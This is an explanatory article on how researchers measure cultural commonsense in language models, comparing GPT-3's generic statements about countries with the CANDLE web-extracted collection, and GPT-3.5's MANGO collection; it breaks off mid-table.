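# Cultural bias and coverage gaps in what language models say about countries and religions

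## How a language model's knowledge of a culture is described and judged

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to ask about the food, dress and customs of places they have never visited. The answers can be false, or true but so general that they tell the reader almost nothing. For example, most people would accept both "German beer is good" and "German beer festivals in October are a celebration of beer drinking", but only the second would become false if Germany were replaced with Belgium, which also has good beer.

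*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) gives both sentences as examples and describes the one about good beer as "correct but too generic". The paper comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, where culture is now widely studied. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in NLP for *CultureMINE*. In March 2026 they searched the field's main archive for "culture" or "cultural" and found over 700 papers from the previous two years.

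### How a model produces a sentence

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", but very low probabilities to "of" and "wasn't".

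The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining. Developers have it predict each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. What the model learns about Germany depends on what writers have put near the name, not on facts entered by hand, so it also picks up writers' bad habits. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with men.

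To write, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the word after that, and carries on. This is sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the network gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. A formula turns each score z into a probability:

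p(i) = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. At τ = 1, the three words have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "cat" to almost 0.9, and doubling it lowers that probability to about 0.5. So the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and a low temperature makes the less likely ones rarer. A detail that few writers mention has a low probability to begin with. But a likely word can still be specific. After "Germans are known for drinking", the most likely next word is surely "beer".

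After pretraining, a model only continues text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes it much better at answering questions and doing what people ask. This step is called instruction tuning. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt, and the model still answers by continuing it one word at a time. There is usually also a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as text silently placed before the user's words to set the model's role and tone.

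### What counts as a statement

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) distinguish general commonsense, such as the nearly universal knowledge that lemons are sour, from cultural commonsense. Cultural commonsense consists of the values, beliefs, norms and behaviours that people in a particular culture or community accept and practise, and that may not be obvious to outsiders. For example, it is commonsense in China, India and Vietnam, but not in Italy or France, that wedding dresses are typically red.

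Cultural commonsense is hard for a language model to learn from text. Shen and colleagues note that people often leave commonsense unspoken and unwritten because they assume others already know it. A family in Hanoi has little reason to write down that brides wear red, though a visitor might.

Researchers study a language model's knowledge of a culture by breaking it into statements, each a single sentence about a country, region or religion. Nguyen and colleagues call a statement an assertion and define it as a triple of a subject (the group), a facet (the aspect of culture) and the sentence itself. Their facets for countries and religions are food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. These overlap, so a sentence about beer festivals could belong under drinks or traditions. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) later replaced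 the facet with a concept of any kind, as in the statement "tipping; Japan; not a common practice".

The 2023 paper uses only single sentences because the main point of a longer passage is harder to identify. A single sentence has less room for context, such as who follows a custom, in which part of the country, how often, and whether their grandchildren still do. "The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding" includes two qualifications, "usually" and "traditional", but many statements have none.

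### Plausible, common, distinctive

In the 2023 paper, Nguyen and colleagues paid raters to score statements on three scales. Plausibility is whether people judge the statement to be generally true of the group it describes. Commonality is whether the raters have heard it before. Distinctiveness is whether it sets the group apart from other groups. Each score is 0 (no), 1 (unclear) or 2 (yes). Three people rated each statement, and the instructions encouraged them to search the web if they didn't recognise it. They rated distinctiveness only if they gave the statement a 1 or 2 for plausibility. That seems sensible, since an invented custom could otherwise score high on distinctiveness.

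The scores can come apart in several ways. Those in the table are illustrations, the sort of thing a rater living abroad might give.

| Statement | Plausibility | Commonality | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German beer festivals in October are a celebration of beer drinking. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Japanese food is enjoyed by many people. | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In ancient China, only the emperor was allowed to wear the color yellow. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
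| Fortune cookies are a traditional dessert in China. | 0 | 2 | not rated |

Fortune cookies are a fixture of Chinese restaurants in America, so many people will have heard the claim, and it is wrong. The rule about yellow is the reverse case, unfamiliar to many outsiders but specific. (A historian of dress might hold out for a 1 on plausibility, since the rule changed between dynasties.)

"Japanese food is enjoyed by many people" is a generic statement because it is plausible but as true of most other groups. In work on commonsense, "generic" also has a technical meaning. A generic sentence in this sense makes a general claim instead of reporting an episode, so "Germans like their currywurst" counts as generic and "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" does not. Nguyen and colleagues use the word in both senses. They want sentences that are generic in the technical sense and try to remove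 the uninformative ones.

Distinctiveness also depends on which cultures are compared. Red wedding dresses distinguish India from Italy but not from Vietnam, and a rater asked about "others" has to decide which others to consider. Software can at least keep the comparison consistent by checking how rarely similar sentences appear for other countries, which the 2023 paper also does.

Plausibility scores also need caution because they reflect what raters believe. The raters come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs whose workers live mostly in the United States and India. A statement about weddings in Chad can score well because it sounds right to someone in Ohio. Commonality depends even more on the raters, so a custom that every Chadian knows could score 0. Agreement among the raters is also only fair. An average over many statements can still be informative, but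 the score of a single statement isn't very reliable.

### Four ways to fail

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) uses the usual term, hallucination, for content that sounds plausible but is incorrect or unsupported. False statements are in principle the easiest failure to recognise, but catching them takes someone who knows the culture, and for small or distant groups the raters may not include such a person.

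A model could fill a page on Laos and a page on Bolivia with generic statements about colourful festivals and the importance of family without making an error in either. A study that measures only accuracy will therefore miss how generic the pages are.

A stereotype is a fixed, oversimplified belief about a group, applied to its members whatever they are like. It can get full marks on all three scales. "Germans drink beer" is plausible, everyone has heard it, and many raters would call it distinctive. It becomes a problem when every German character in a story drinks beer. In the 2024 paper, Nguyen and colleagues have raters score stereotype avoidance separately, along with linguistic accuracy and "cultural relevance" (their version of plausibility). They no longer use distinctiveness. The two papers' scores are not interchangeable because the criteria differ, even though both use a scale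 from 0 to 2.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that collecting facts about groups from what people write about those groups can yield only stereotypes. Their example is "pop", a word for fizzy drinks in the American Midwest. Ordering a "pop" is evidence of where the speaker comes from. The idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is a different piece of knowledge, which Americans pass around and joke about, and it can outlive the habit. Pittsburghers still have a reputation as unpretentious working people, though many of them now have jobs in hospitals and universities. A program that mines the web for sentences of the form "people in this group do this" collects such reputations, which show how the writers see the group.

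Zhou and colleagues use "stereotype" in an unusual sense, taken from the linguist William Labov, who applied it to forms of speech that people openly comment on. A belief can be a stereotype in this sense and still be correct. For example, travellers tell each other that tipping is uncommon in Japan, and a traveller who acts on this will do fine. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that such collections can be useful. Their argument is hard to dispute on one point, which is that the collections omit anything nobody finds worth remarking on. Since commonsense mostly goes unwritten, they could be missing a great deal.

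A coverage gap is a group or facet on which a model produces little, or little that is specific and correct. Zhou and colleagues split coverage into breadth, the number of cultures a system can deal with, and depth, how much information it has on each. Dhingra uses "erasure" for the related case in which a group is almost absent from a model's output. Ratings of individual statements cannot reveal a gap, because raters see only the statements the model produced. If a model produced forty good sentences about Japan and two equally good ones about Chad, the two countries would get the same average rating.

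Fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, a developer who tries to reduce generic statements by pushing a model towards whatever sets a country apart could get more stereotypes or invented details. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar tension, in which researchers want models to respond differently to different cultures without reducing people to their culture.

### Countries and religions as units

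Every score described so far is for a label, usually the name of a country. Countries are convenient labels because there is a finite list of them, and each has a name and an adjective that software can search for. Some things are also uniform within a country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), for example, tests models on units of measurement and currency, where the right answer is 104 °F for an American and 40 °C for a French person. Zhou and colleagues looked at 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures.

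In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks, standard sets of test material for models. They object that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences inside a country. One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. Drawing on anthropologists' work, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues argue that states are political creations shaped by colonial history, changing economies and movement across borders. Nguyen and colleagues would like groups to be as specific as teenage girls in Korea or French people of North African descent.

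Customs also cross borders, and the countries that share one aren't always in the same region. Besides the red wedding dresses, Shen and colleagues mention the belief that a visitor should bring a gift, which they attribute to Romania, Japan and Russia but not to the United States or Finland.

Nguyen and colleagues remark that religions differ from one another more clearly than countries do, but a large religion has believers in dozens of countries, and what they eat at a feast depends heavily on where they live. A statement about Muslim food that holds in Indonesia, Bosnia and Senegal will probably concern a rule, such as avoiding pork, and leave out nearly all the dishes people eat. The 2024 collection also mixes religion with geography by listing "Islamic countries" among its religions, next to Christianity and Hinduism. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that one rater's answers reflect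 that person's own relationship with a culture or religion and cannot stand for the whole of it.

The choice of unit, such as a country or an ethnic group, affects the ratings. Pongal is a mainly Tamil harvest festival. A careful rater may find a sentence about Pongal less plausible when it is attached to India than when it is attached to Tamils, because most Indians don't celebrate the festival. A custom that several neighbouring countries share scores lower on distinctiveness, however much it matters to the people who keep it. Any collection that sorts by country and rewards high scores therefore puts both minority customs and shared customs at a disadvantage.

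Few of the critics want to stop using countries altogether. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating such stand-ins for culture as "partial windows". Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing groups to suit the application. For a healthcare chatbot, for example, dividing users by how much medicine they understand may be more useful than dividing them by nationality. When someone asks what people drink in Germany, the question is already about a country, but a careful answer can still mention that the October beer festivals are mainly a Bavarian custom.

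## GPT-3's sentences about 196 countries and 14 religions

A developer who needs thousands of statements about the world's cultures can collect them from web pages or ask a language model to write them. In the 2023 paper that uses the three rating scales, Nguyen and colleagues tried both. They built a program called CANDLE to extract statements from the web, and they asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, to write others. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its scores don't describe current models. The comparison is still worth examining closely because a good part of the difference between the two collections could come from how Nguyen and colleagues gathered and picked the sentences.

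### One prompt, 188,061 sentences

Nguyen and colleagues used a single template for every prompt. For Vietnam and food, the prompt was "Please write 20 short sentences about notable food culture in Vietnam." They used davinci-002, which they describe as the largest GPT-3 model, and ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7 to get some variety. The 196 countries and 14 religions, each with five facets, gave 1,050 prompts and at most 210,000 sentences. They obtained 188,061 unique sentences.

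GPT-3 therefore seldom repeated a sentence word for word, but it did repeat itself in other ways. For example, two sentences about Vietnam count as unique even though one describes the drinking culture as "very healthy" because many traditional drinks contain natural ingredients, and the other describes it as "very refreshing" because many traditional drinks contain fresh ingredients.

CANDLE looked for sentences about the facets "drinks" and "clothing", but the prompts asked GPT-3 about "drinking culture" and "clothing habits". "Drinking culture" usually means alcohol and how people behave around it, so an answer about the drinking culture of Vietnam is likely to mention bars and may leave out coffee.

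Nguyen writes in his doctoral thesis, *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge* (2024), that this simple template was insufficient and often led to evasive and overly generic answers. His next project gave GPT-3.5 examples and detailed instructions, and the resulting collection scored higher than CANDLE's.

### From 8 billion sentences to 60,000 clusters

CANDLE starts from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of 365 million English web articles with about 8 billion sentences. The corpus's makers had already filtered out duplicates, computer code, very short pages and offensive language. CANDLE searches this text for statements about 386 groups: 272 places (countries, continents, regions and US states), 14 religions and 100 occupations. It works in six steps. The counts below are for food in the 196 countries.

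1. Software keeps every sentence that mentions one of the countries, under its own name or one of 705 alternatives such as "the States". This leaves 300 million sentences.
2. Handwritten rules keep general claims and throw out anecdotes. Nguyen and colleagues took the rules from an earlier project and dropped those that did harm. For example, a ban on sentences that open with "the" would have removed "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food". About 13 million sentences remain.
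3. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares each sentence with "This text is about food". The sentence stays if the model gives this a probability of at least 0.5, and gives no more than 0.3 to any unwanted topic, such as politics or business. That leaves 769,000.
4. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, so that "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" ends up with "Fried rice is a famous dish from China". A smaller GPT-3 model, curie-001, then writes one short sentence to stand for the whole cluster. There are 42,000 clusters at this point.
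5. Words and short phrases that occur in more than 60% of a cluster's sentences become its labels, for example "miso soup".
6. CANDLE ranks the clusters by how interesting they are and removes those that match any of about 200 patterns, which one engineer wrote in a day. The phrase "the menu" suggests an advertisement, and "German Shepherd" is a dog. About 8,800 clusters survive.

The output for all groups and facets totals 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. Anyone can browse them on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *What is Candle?* page, which shows each cluster's size and scores.

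Because of the fourth step, most of the final sentences are not ones people wrote. In an example from the thesis, curie-001 was given five sentences about Chinese funerals. Four name white as the colour, and the other says that guests at a traditional funeral should wear sombre colours. The model summarised them as "In China, white is the traditional color for funerals and mourning." This leaves out the guests and the possibility that they dress differently from the family.

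### How CANDLE scores distinctiveness

"Chinese food is good" is a common statement on the web, so ranking by frequency alone would put it near the top. CANDLE therefore averages four scores, each between 0 and 1. Frequency depends on the size of the cluster relative to others for the same group and facet. Specificity is the share of nouns in the summary sentence. Relevance is the average probability from the third step. Distinctiveness adapts the idea from document search that a word found in only a few documents indicates their topic better than a word found in nearly all of them.

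For a cluster c, CANDLE computes

IDF(c) = Σ size(c′) / Σ [size(c′) × σ(c, c′)]

Both sums run over all clusters c′ for the same facet and the same kind of group, such as drinks in all countries. A cluster's size is the number of sentences in it. The term σ(c, c′) is 1 if the two summary sentences have a similarity of at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the software replaces the names of the groups with the same blank, so "Tea is popular in Turkey" and "Tea is popular in Kenya" count as the same claim. The formula therefore divides the number of sentences in all the clusters by the number in clusters that resemble c, including c itself. CANDLE then takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

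Take an imaginary collection of 1,000 sentences about drinks. If 200 of them are in clusters that resemble "Tea is popular", the ratio is 1,000/200 = 5. If only 10 resemble a rare custom, such as putting ice cubes in beer, the ratio is 100. The natural logarithms are 1.61 and 4.61. To rescale them, suppose that the most widespread claim in the collection covers 500 sentences (a ratio of 2, with a logarithm of 0.69) and the rarest covers 5 (a ratio of 200, with a logarithm of 5.30). Subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range gives:

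- tea: (1.61 − 0.69) / (5.30 − 0.69) = 0.20
- beer with ice: (4.61 − 0.69) / (5.30 − 0.69) = 0.85

Without the logarithm, the rarest claim would stretch the scale so much that tea would get 0.02 and beer with ice 0.49.

The formula counts sentences rather than countries, so the 200 sentences about tea would get the same score whether they came from twenty countries or one. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 sentences describe October beer festivals unique to Germany. Their ratio is 3.3 and their score is 0.11, lower than tea's. A custom can therefore lose points for being famous as well as for being shared. The frequency score partly offsets this.

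When countries share a custom, the loss in score depends on how much people write about each country. Hundreds of English sentences about red wedding dresses in India would lower the custom's score for Vietnam, even if only three sentences described it there.

### What the raters thought

To compare the two collections, Nguyen and colleagues drew 500 sentences about countries from each, 100 per facet, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate them. The first three rows are averages on the scale from 0 to 2.

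| | GPT-3 | CANDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Commonality | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Rated offensive | 1% | 1% |
| Average length in characters | 81 | 75 |

The raters found GPT-3's sentences about as believable as the other set but less distinctive. A test of accuracy alone would have shown little difference between them. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the result as a known weakness of language models, which tend to be evasive and too general.

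The gap of 0.16 isn't large. Raising about 40 of the 500 GPT-3 sentences from a score of 0 to a score of 2 would close it. CANDLE's own average of 0.89 is also low. According to the thesis, raters were told that 0 meant a statement applies to many cultures, 1 that it applies to several, and 2 that it applies to only a few or just this one. CANDLE's average is therefore closer to "several" than to "many", but far from unique.

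Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The paper gives no margin of error, but even if the scores were scattered as widely as the scale permits, the difference between two averages of 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.06. The gap in distinctiveness is more than twice that, but the gap in commonality is only 0.09, so chance is harder to rule out there.

To show how far the raters agreed, Nguyen and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

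κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.26 for plausibility, 0.25 for distinctiveness and 0.13 for commonality. The low figure for commonality is unsurprising, since two people can truthfully give different answers about whether they have heard of something. Random disagreement favours neither GPT-3 nor CANDLE, so it does little to distort the comparison.

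A blind spot shared by American and Indian raters would be harder to remove by averaging their ratings. The paper's evidence that most of the workers come from those two countries dates from 2010. A rater needs some idea of what people drink in Senegal and Niger to decide whether a drink sets Mali apart. Raters could look this up, but they were paid 50 cents for a task of five sentences, with at least three questions about each. At 12 dollars an hour, that pays for two and a half minutes.

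The commonality scores show that raters had heard of CANDLE's statements at least as often as GPT-3's. This counts against the explanation that CANDLE did better because its sentences were more obscure and raters took anything unfamiliar to be unique.

### Jeans, shoes and coats

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with five sentences from each collection about clothing in China. GPT-3 produced these five: Chinese people also like modern clothes such as jeans and t-shirts; shoes are very important in Chinese culture; people like to dress their children in very cute clothes; little girls often wear dresses and boys shorts; and in winter people wear coats and scarves to keep warm. They point out that none of this is specific to China. The sentences would be just as plausible about Canada, except perhaps the one about shoes, which would be an odd claim about any country.

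CANDLE's five sentences cover the red wedding dress, the emperor's yellow, white clothes at funerals, new clothes for the New Year, and the costumes in Chinese opera, which are described as "very colorful and important". Their quality is uneven. New clothes for the New Year are also a custom in Vietnam, and the sentence about opera is nearly as uninformative as the one about shoes.

The paper presents these lists as anecdotal evidence, and the prompt explains some of the contrast. Jeans, and a coat when it's cold, are a reasonable answer to a question about "clothing habits", but less so to one about "notable" habits. All of CANDLE's sentences concern weddings, funerals, festivals, the stage or the imperial court. GPT-3's answers may be easy to guess, but a reader would learn more from them about what people in Chengdu wear to the office.

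### Guess the country

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the sentences identify a country. They took 100 random countries and, for each facet, showed GPT-3 itself, at temperature 0, five sentences about a country with its name blanked out. GPT-3 had to name the country. They chose it because they wanted a player with wide knowledge of many cultures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

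| Facet | GPT-3's sentences | CANDLE's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 63 | 85 |
| Drinks | 30 | 74 |
| Clothing | 44 | 62 |
| Rituals | 70 | 76 |
| Traditions | 84 | 80 |
| Average | 58.2 | 75.4 |

The thesis shows the drinks round for Vietnam. GPT-3's five sentences include the two about healthy and refreshing traditional drinks. The other three are that drinking is a way to relax and unwind, that there are many bars and nightclubs, and that beer is the most popular type of alcohol. The player answered "Germany" from these sentences. The player answered "Vietnam" from CANDLE's sentences, which mention iced coffee, a strong coffee culture, snake wine, beer with ice cubes and a pickled lime called chanh muối.

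This result is weaker evidence than the human ratings, though it looks more dramatic, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different rule to choose the five sentences from each collection. They took CANDLE's top five by the combined score, which rewards distinctiveness, but GPT-3's five most frequent. GPT-3 rarely produced the same sentence twice, so the few that recurred were the ones it was most likely to write, and those tend to be stock phrases. A fairer game would have ranked GPT-3's sentences with CANDLE's formula, or drawn five at random from each collection.

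Drinks alone account for half of the difference between the averages. For this facet, the prompt used the phrase "drinking culture", so the Vietnamese bars and nightclubs are unsurprising. Without drinks, the averages are about 65% and 76%.

Each round had 100 countries, so GPT-3's lead of four countries on traditions could easily be luck, and so could CANDLE's lead of six on rituals. CANDLE has a clear advantage only in food, drinks and clothing. GPT-3's sentences about traditions led to 84 correct answers out of 100, so it could be specific about some things. Even its vague sentences about drinks led to 30 correct answers, while random guessing among 196 countries would be right about once in 200 tries.

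The game also rewards clues that describe very little. The words "chanh muối" are in Vietnamese spelling, and a player who recognises the language needs to know nothing about limes. (The sentence they appear in is mostly about cooking.)

In the Vietnam round, GPT-3 recognised the country from iced coffee and snake wine, so it had some association between Vietnam and these drinks. But when the prompt asked for Vietnamese drinking culture, the five sentences it produced most often mentioned neither. Although recognising a country from clues is easier than coming up with the clues, for people as well, this suggests something the ratings can't show, that at least some of the generic sentences were not due to missing knowledge. In a separate test, placing two relevant CANDLE statements before each question raised GPT-3's score on culture quizzes from 77% to 81.4%.

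### Web text or tidying up?

Another comparison in the paper makes it doubtful that people on the web write more specific sentences than GPT-3 did. Nguyen and colleagues compared CANDLE with three older collections, using 100 sentences from each about the United States, China, India, Germany and France. They included CANDLE twice, once with the original web sentences and once with the summaries that curie-001 wrote.

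Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, collected statements by asking people directly about six rituals in the United States and India. These rituals, such as weddings, funerals and birthdays, occur almost everywhere. The other two collections come from questions that people ask online.

*Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (Romero, Razniewski and colleagues, 2019) presents Quasimodo, a collection of general everyday knowledge that includes some statements about countries and religions. It is built from questions, because people often take a fact for granted when they ask one. Anyone who asks "Why do dogs bark?" already knows that dogs bark. Romero and colleagues took questions from forums such as Reddit and Quora, and collected 11.6 million more by typing the beginnings of questions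 into Google and Bing and recording the suggested endings.

*StereoKG* (Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method on Reddit and Twitter, with questions that begin "Why are" or "Why do" followed by one of ten groups. The groups are five nationalities plus Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and atheists.

| Collection | Plausibility | Commonality | Distinctiveness | Rated offensive |
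|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 2% |
| StereoKG | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Quasimodo | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 13% |
| CANDLE, web sentences | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1% |
| CANDLE, summaries | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1% |

The summaries score 0.27 higher on distinctiveness than the web sentences they summarise, a larger gap than the 0.16 between CANDLE and GPT-3. The web sentences score 0.76, barely above GPT-3's 0.73 for all 196 countries. These last two scores come from different sets of countries, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that raw web text is much more distinctive than GPT-3's.

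Clustering probably explains part of the improvement. If a thousand web pages praise Chinese food, a randomly drawn web sentence will often come from one of them, but the list of summaries covers all that praise in a single line. GPT-3's sentences were not clustered or summarised, so each variation on refreshing traditional drinks had its own chance of reaching the raters. Nguyen and colleagues could have processed GPT-3's 188,061 sentences in the same way, and the gap might have shrunk.

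The rest may come from the summaries, which a GPT-3 model wrote. In that sense the experiment compared GPT-3 relying on its training with a smaller GPT-3 model that had several relevant sentences in its prompt. The smaller model wrote "In China, white is the traditional color for funerals and mourning" when its prompt contained the facts.

People also produce generic statements. They supplied the statements in Acharya and colleagues' collection, which raters found plausible and familiar but which scored only 0.25 on distinctiveness. Most people in most countries have cake, presents or a party on their birthday, and will say so if asked.

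### Where the offensive statements came from

The figures for offensiveness count every statement that at least one of three raters marked as inappropriate or offensive. That is a strict rule, but it was the same for all the collections. (The running text of the paper lists StereoKG and Quasimodo in the opposite order from its table. The percentages here follow the table.)

The high figures fit the sources, since people go online to ask about what annoys or puzzles them and rarely about ordinary habits. Romero and colleagues warn that frequent searches are often about sensational and untypical things, and they checked their candidates against Wikipedia, books and image labels to weed these out. A program that classifies the tone of text labeled 49% of StereoKG's entries on the French as negative, and 21% of those on the Germans. The words most closely tied to the French include "elitist"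 and "croissants", and those for the Germans include "ww2" and "disciplined".

Deshpande and colleagues set out to collect stereotypes as well as cultural knowledge in StereoKG, so it would be a little unfair to treat its 18% as a failure. They use the two terms interchangeably because they found the boundary between them unclear. Three students, from Germany, India and Iran, checked 100 entries and had heard of only about a fifth of them before. An entry was more likely to be familiar if several people had asked the same question.

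StereoKG also covers some groups far more than others. It contains 1,071 entries on Americans and 842 on Muslims, but only 102 on Hindus and 43 on Jews. These numbers reflect how often English-speaking users of two websites asked about each group.

CANDLE's figure of 1% is due in good part to its source, whose makers had already removed pages with offensive language. GPT-3 matched that figure without any filtering by Nguyen and colleagues. The raters hardly ever found its statements about countries offensive, though the statements may have been dull.

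### Religions, and countries with little to find

Nguyen and colleagues collected GPT-3's sentences about 14 religions but report no human ratings of them, and the guessing game used only countries. The finding that GPT-3 was more generic than CANDLE therefore applies only to countries. The only ratings for religions are of CANDLE's statements, from samples of 100 for each kind of group.

| Kind of group | Plausibility | Commonality | Distinctiveness |
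|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| Religions | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| Occupations | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

Statements about religions were as plausible as those about places and more distinctive. Raters gave 72% of the statements about religions a distinctiveness score of at least 1, compared with 61% of those about places. Based on these scores, Nguyen and colleagues remark that religions differ from one another more clearly than countries do.

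Subject matter may also contribute, but it explains little of the difference. Rituals and traditions make up nearly two thirds of CANDLE's clusters on religions, against about half of those on places, and in a separate rating of statements about countries, rituals scored 1.20 on distinctiveness while food scored 0.97. However, weighting the country scores by the religions' mix of facets raises the average by only about 0.04. A simpler possibility is that raters had fewer religions to compare, since it's easier for a religion to differ from 13 others than for a country to differ from 195.

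CANDLE's average distinctiveness for countries was 1.11 in that separate rating, up from 0.89 in the comparison with GPT-3. The collection was the same, but this time the raters first judged whether a statement was about its facet and skipped the other questions if it wasn't. The gap between CANDLE's two scores is bigger than the gap between GPT-3 and CANDLE, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different exercises.

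The averages don't show which countries scored poorly. CANDLE's summaries scored 1.50 on plausibility for the five well-known countries but 1.25 in the sample from all 196. It is unclear from the ratings whether the statements about less prominent countries were worse or the raters knew too little about those countries to say yes with confidence.

CANDLE's counts at least show where material is lacking. It has nearly 13,000 clusters about food in its 272 places, or about 48 for each, but only 1,237 about clothing, fewer than five for each. Many countries may therefore not have had five good sentences for the clothing round of the guessing game. For the 14 religions, CANDLE found 3,026 clusters on rituals and 141 on clothing. The amount of text also varied enormously between groups. For 15 of the 386, CANDLE capped its input at 50,000 sentences per facet.

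In his thesis, Nguyen calls size a crude proxy for coverage, since a huge collection could still concern only a few cultures. He also stresses that such a source records what English-speaking internet users write, which may not be true. A custom that people discuss only in Amharic or Lao can't enter CANDLE until someone describes it in English.

Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 200 sentences on each facet of each group, as many on the clothing of Tuvalu as on the food of France. Counting sentences would therefore not have revealed a gap in coverage, because a model with little information about a group can still fill the quota with generic sentences about cute clothes for children and the importance of shoes.

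## Knowledge collections drawn from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 about clothing in China without asking what sets China apart, and the model wrote about jeans and winter coats. Two later projects used more specific prompts. For MANGO, a 2024 collection, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, how cultures differ. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for chains of events, such as the steps of a wedding, in English and in the local language. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores below don't describe its current ones.

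### Asking for a difference

Every MANGO prompt begins with five examples, picked at random from ten that people wrote. Each gives two views of one concept. In one, rice is a staple food in East Asia and a side dish in European countries. In another, a car is important in the US and Germany and a luxury in poorer countries. The prompt then names either a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan, and the model fills in the rest. Given Japan, GPT-3.5 wrote that tipping is not common there, but that Americans expect it in the service industry.

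A language model continues the text in its prompt, so five examples that contrast two cultures make a sixth contrast the most likely continuation. "Japanese food is enjoyed by many people" doesn't fit this pattern because it leaves nothing to write about a second culture. Letting GPT-3.5 choose which concepts and groups to pair also saves money. The project ended up with 31,196 concepts and 10,796 groups, and prompting for every combination would have taken 337 million prompts, many for pairings that make little sense, such as snow shovels in Tuvalu.

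However, this form requires the model to supply a difference even where there hardly is one, which can turn the second culture into a caricature. GPT-3.5 wrote that people in Western countries consider chopsticks "exotic", although many people there are familiar with them. Some generic statements also remain, such as one that South Koreans commonly pat each other on the shoulder or back as encouragement, which people do in much of the world.

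### From half a million statements to 167,396

Nguyen and colleagues started from 19,940 concepts and the 272 places and 14 religions that CANDLE covers. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. They then wrote further prompts using new concepts and new groups from the answers, including Inuit communities and Amazonian tribes. This produced 581,563 distinct statements. Simple filters removed statements longer than 25 words or about vague groups such as "Some parts of Asia", leaving 507,780.

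Many of these repeated each other. Software sorted them in three steps:

1. It grouped similar concepts, such as "tipping", "leaving tip" and "tipping at restaurants".
2. It grouped similar cultures, such as "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture".
3. For each pairing of a concept group with a culture group, it put statements with similar meanings into clusters.

Comparing half a million statements at once would have taken far too much computing, so the first two steps divided them into batches of at most 463. This produced 167,396 clusters averaging three statements each, and GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence to represent each cluster. For example, GPT-3.5 had generated nine statements about tipping in Japan, in four different wordings, and these became one sentence saying that tipping is uncommon and can seem rude. The whole job cost $112.

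Clustering removes repetition, but it cannot make a vague statement specific. The size of a cluster in CANDLE reflects how many sentences on the web make the same claim, while in MANGO it reflects how often GPT-3.5 generated that claim. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trace a MANGO statement to its source, whereas a CANDLE statement can be traced to web pages.

### Better ratings, but not for distinctiveness

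Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated 300 statements from each collection on a scale from 0 to 2, with three workers per statement. "Cultural relevance" is MANGO's version of plausibility.

| Collection | Number of statements | Cultural relevance | Stereotype avoidance | Linguistic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
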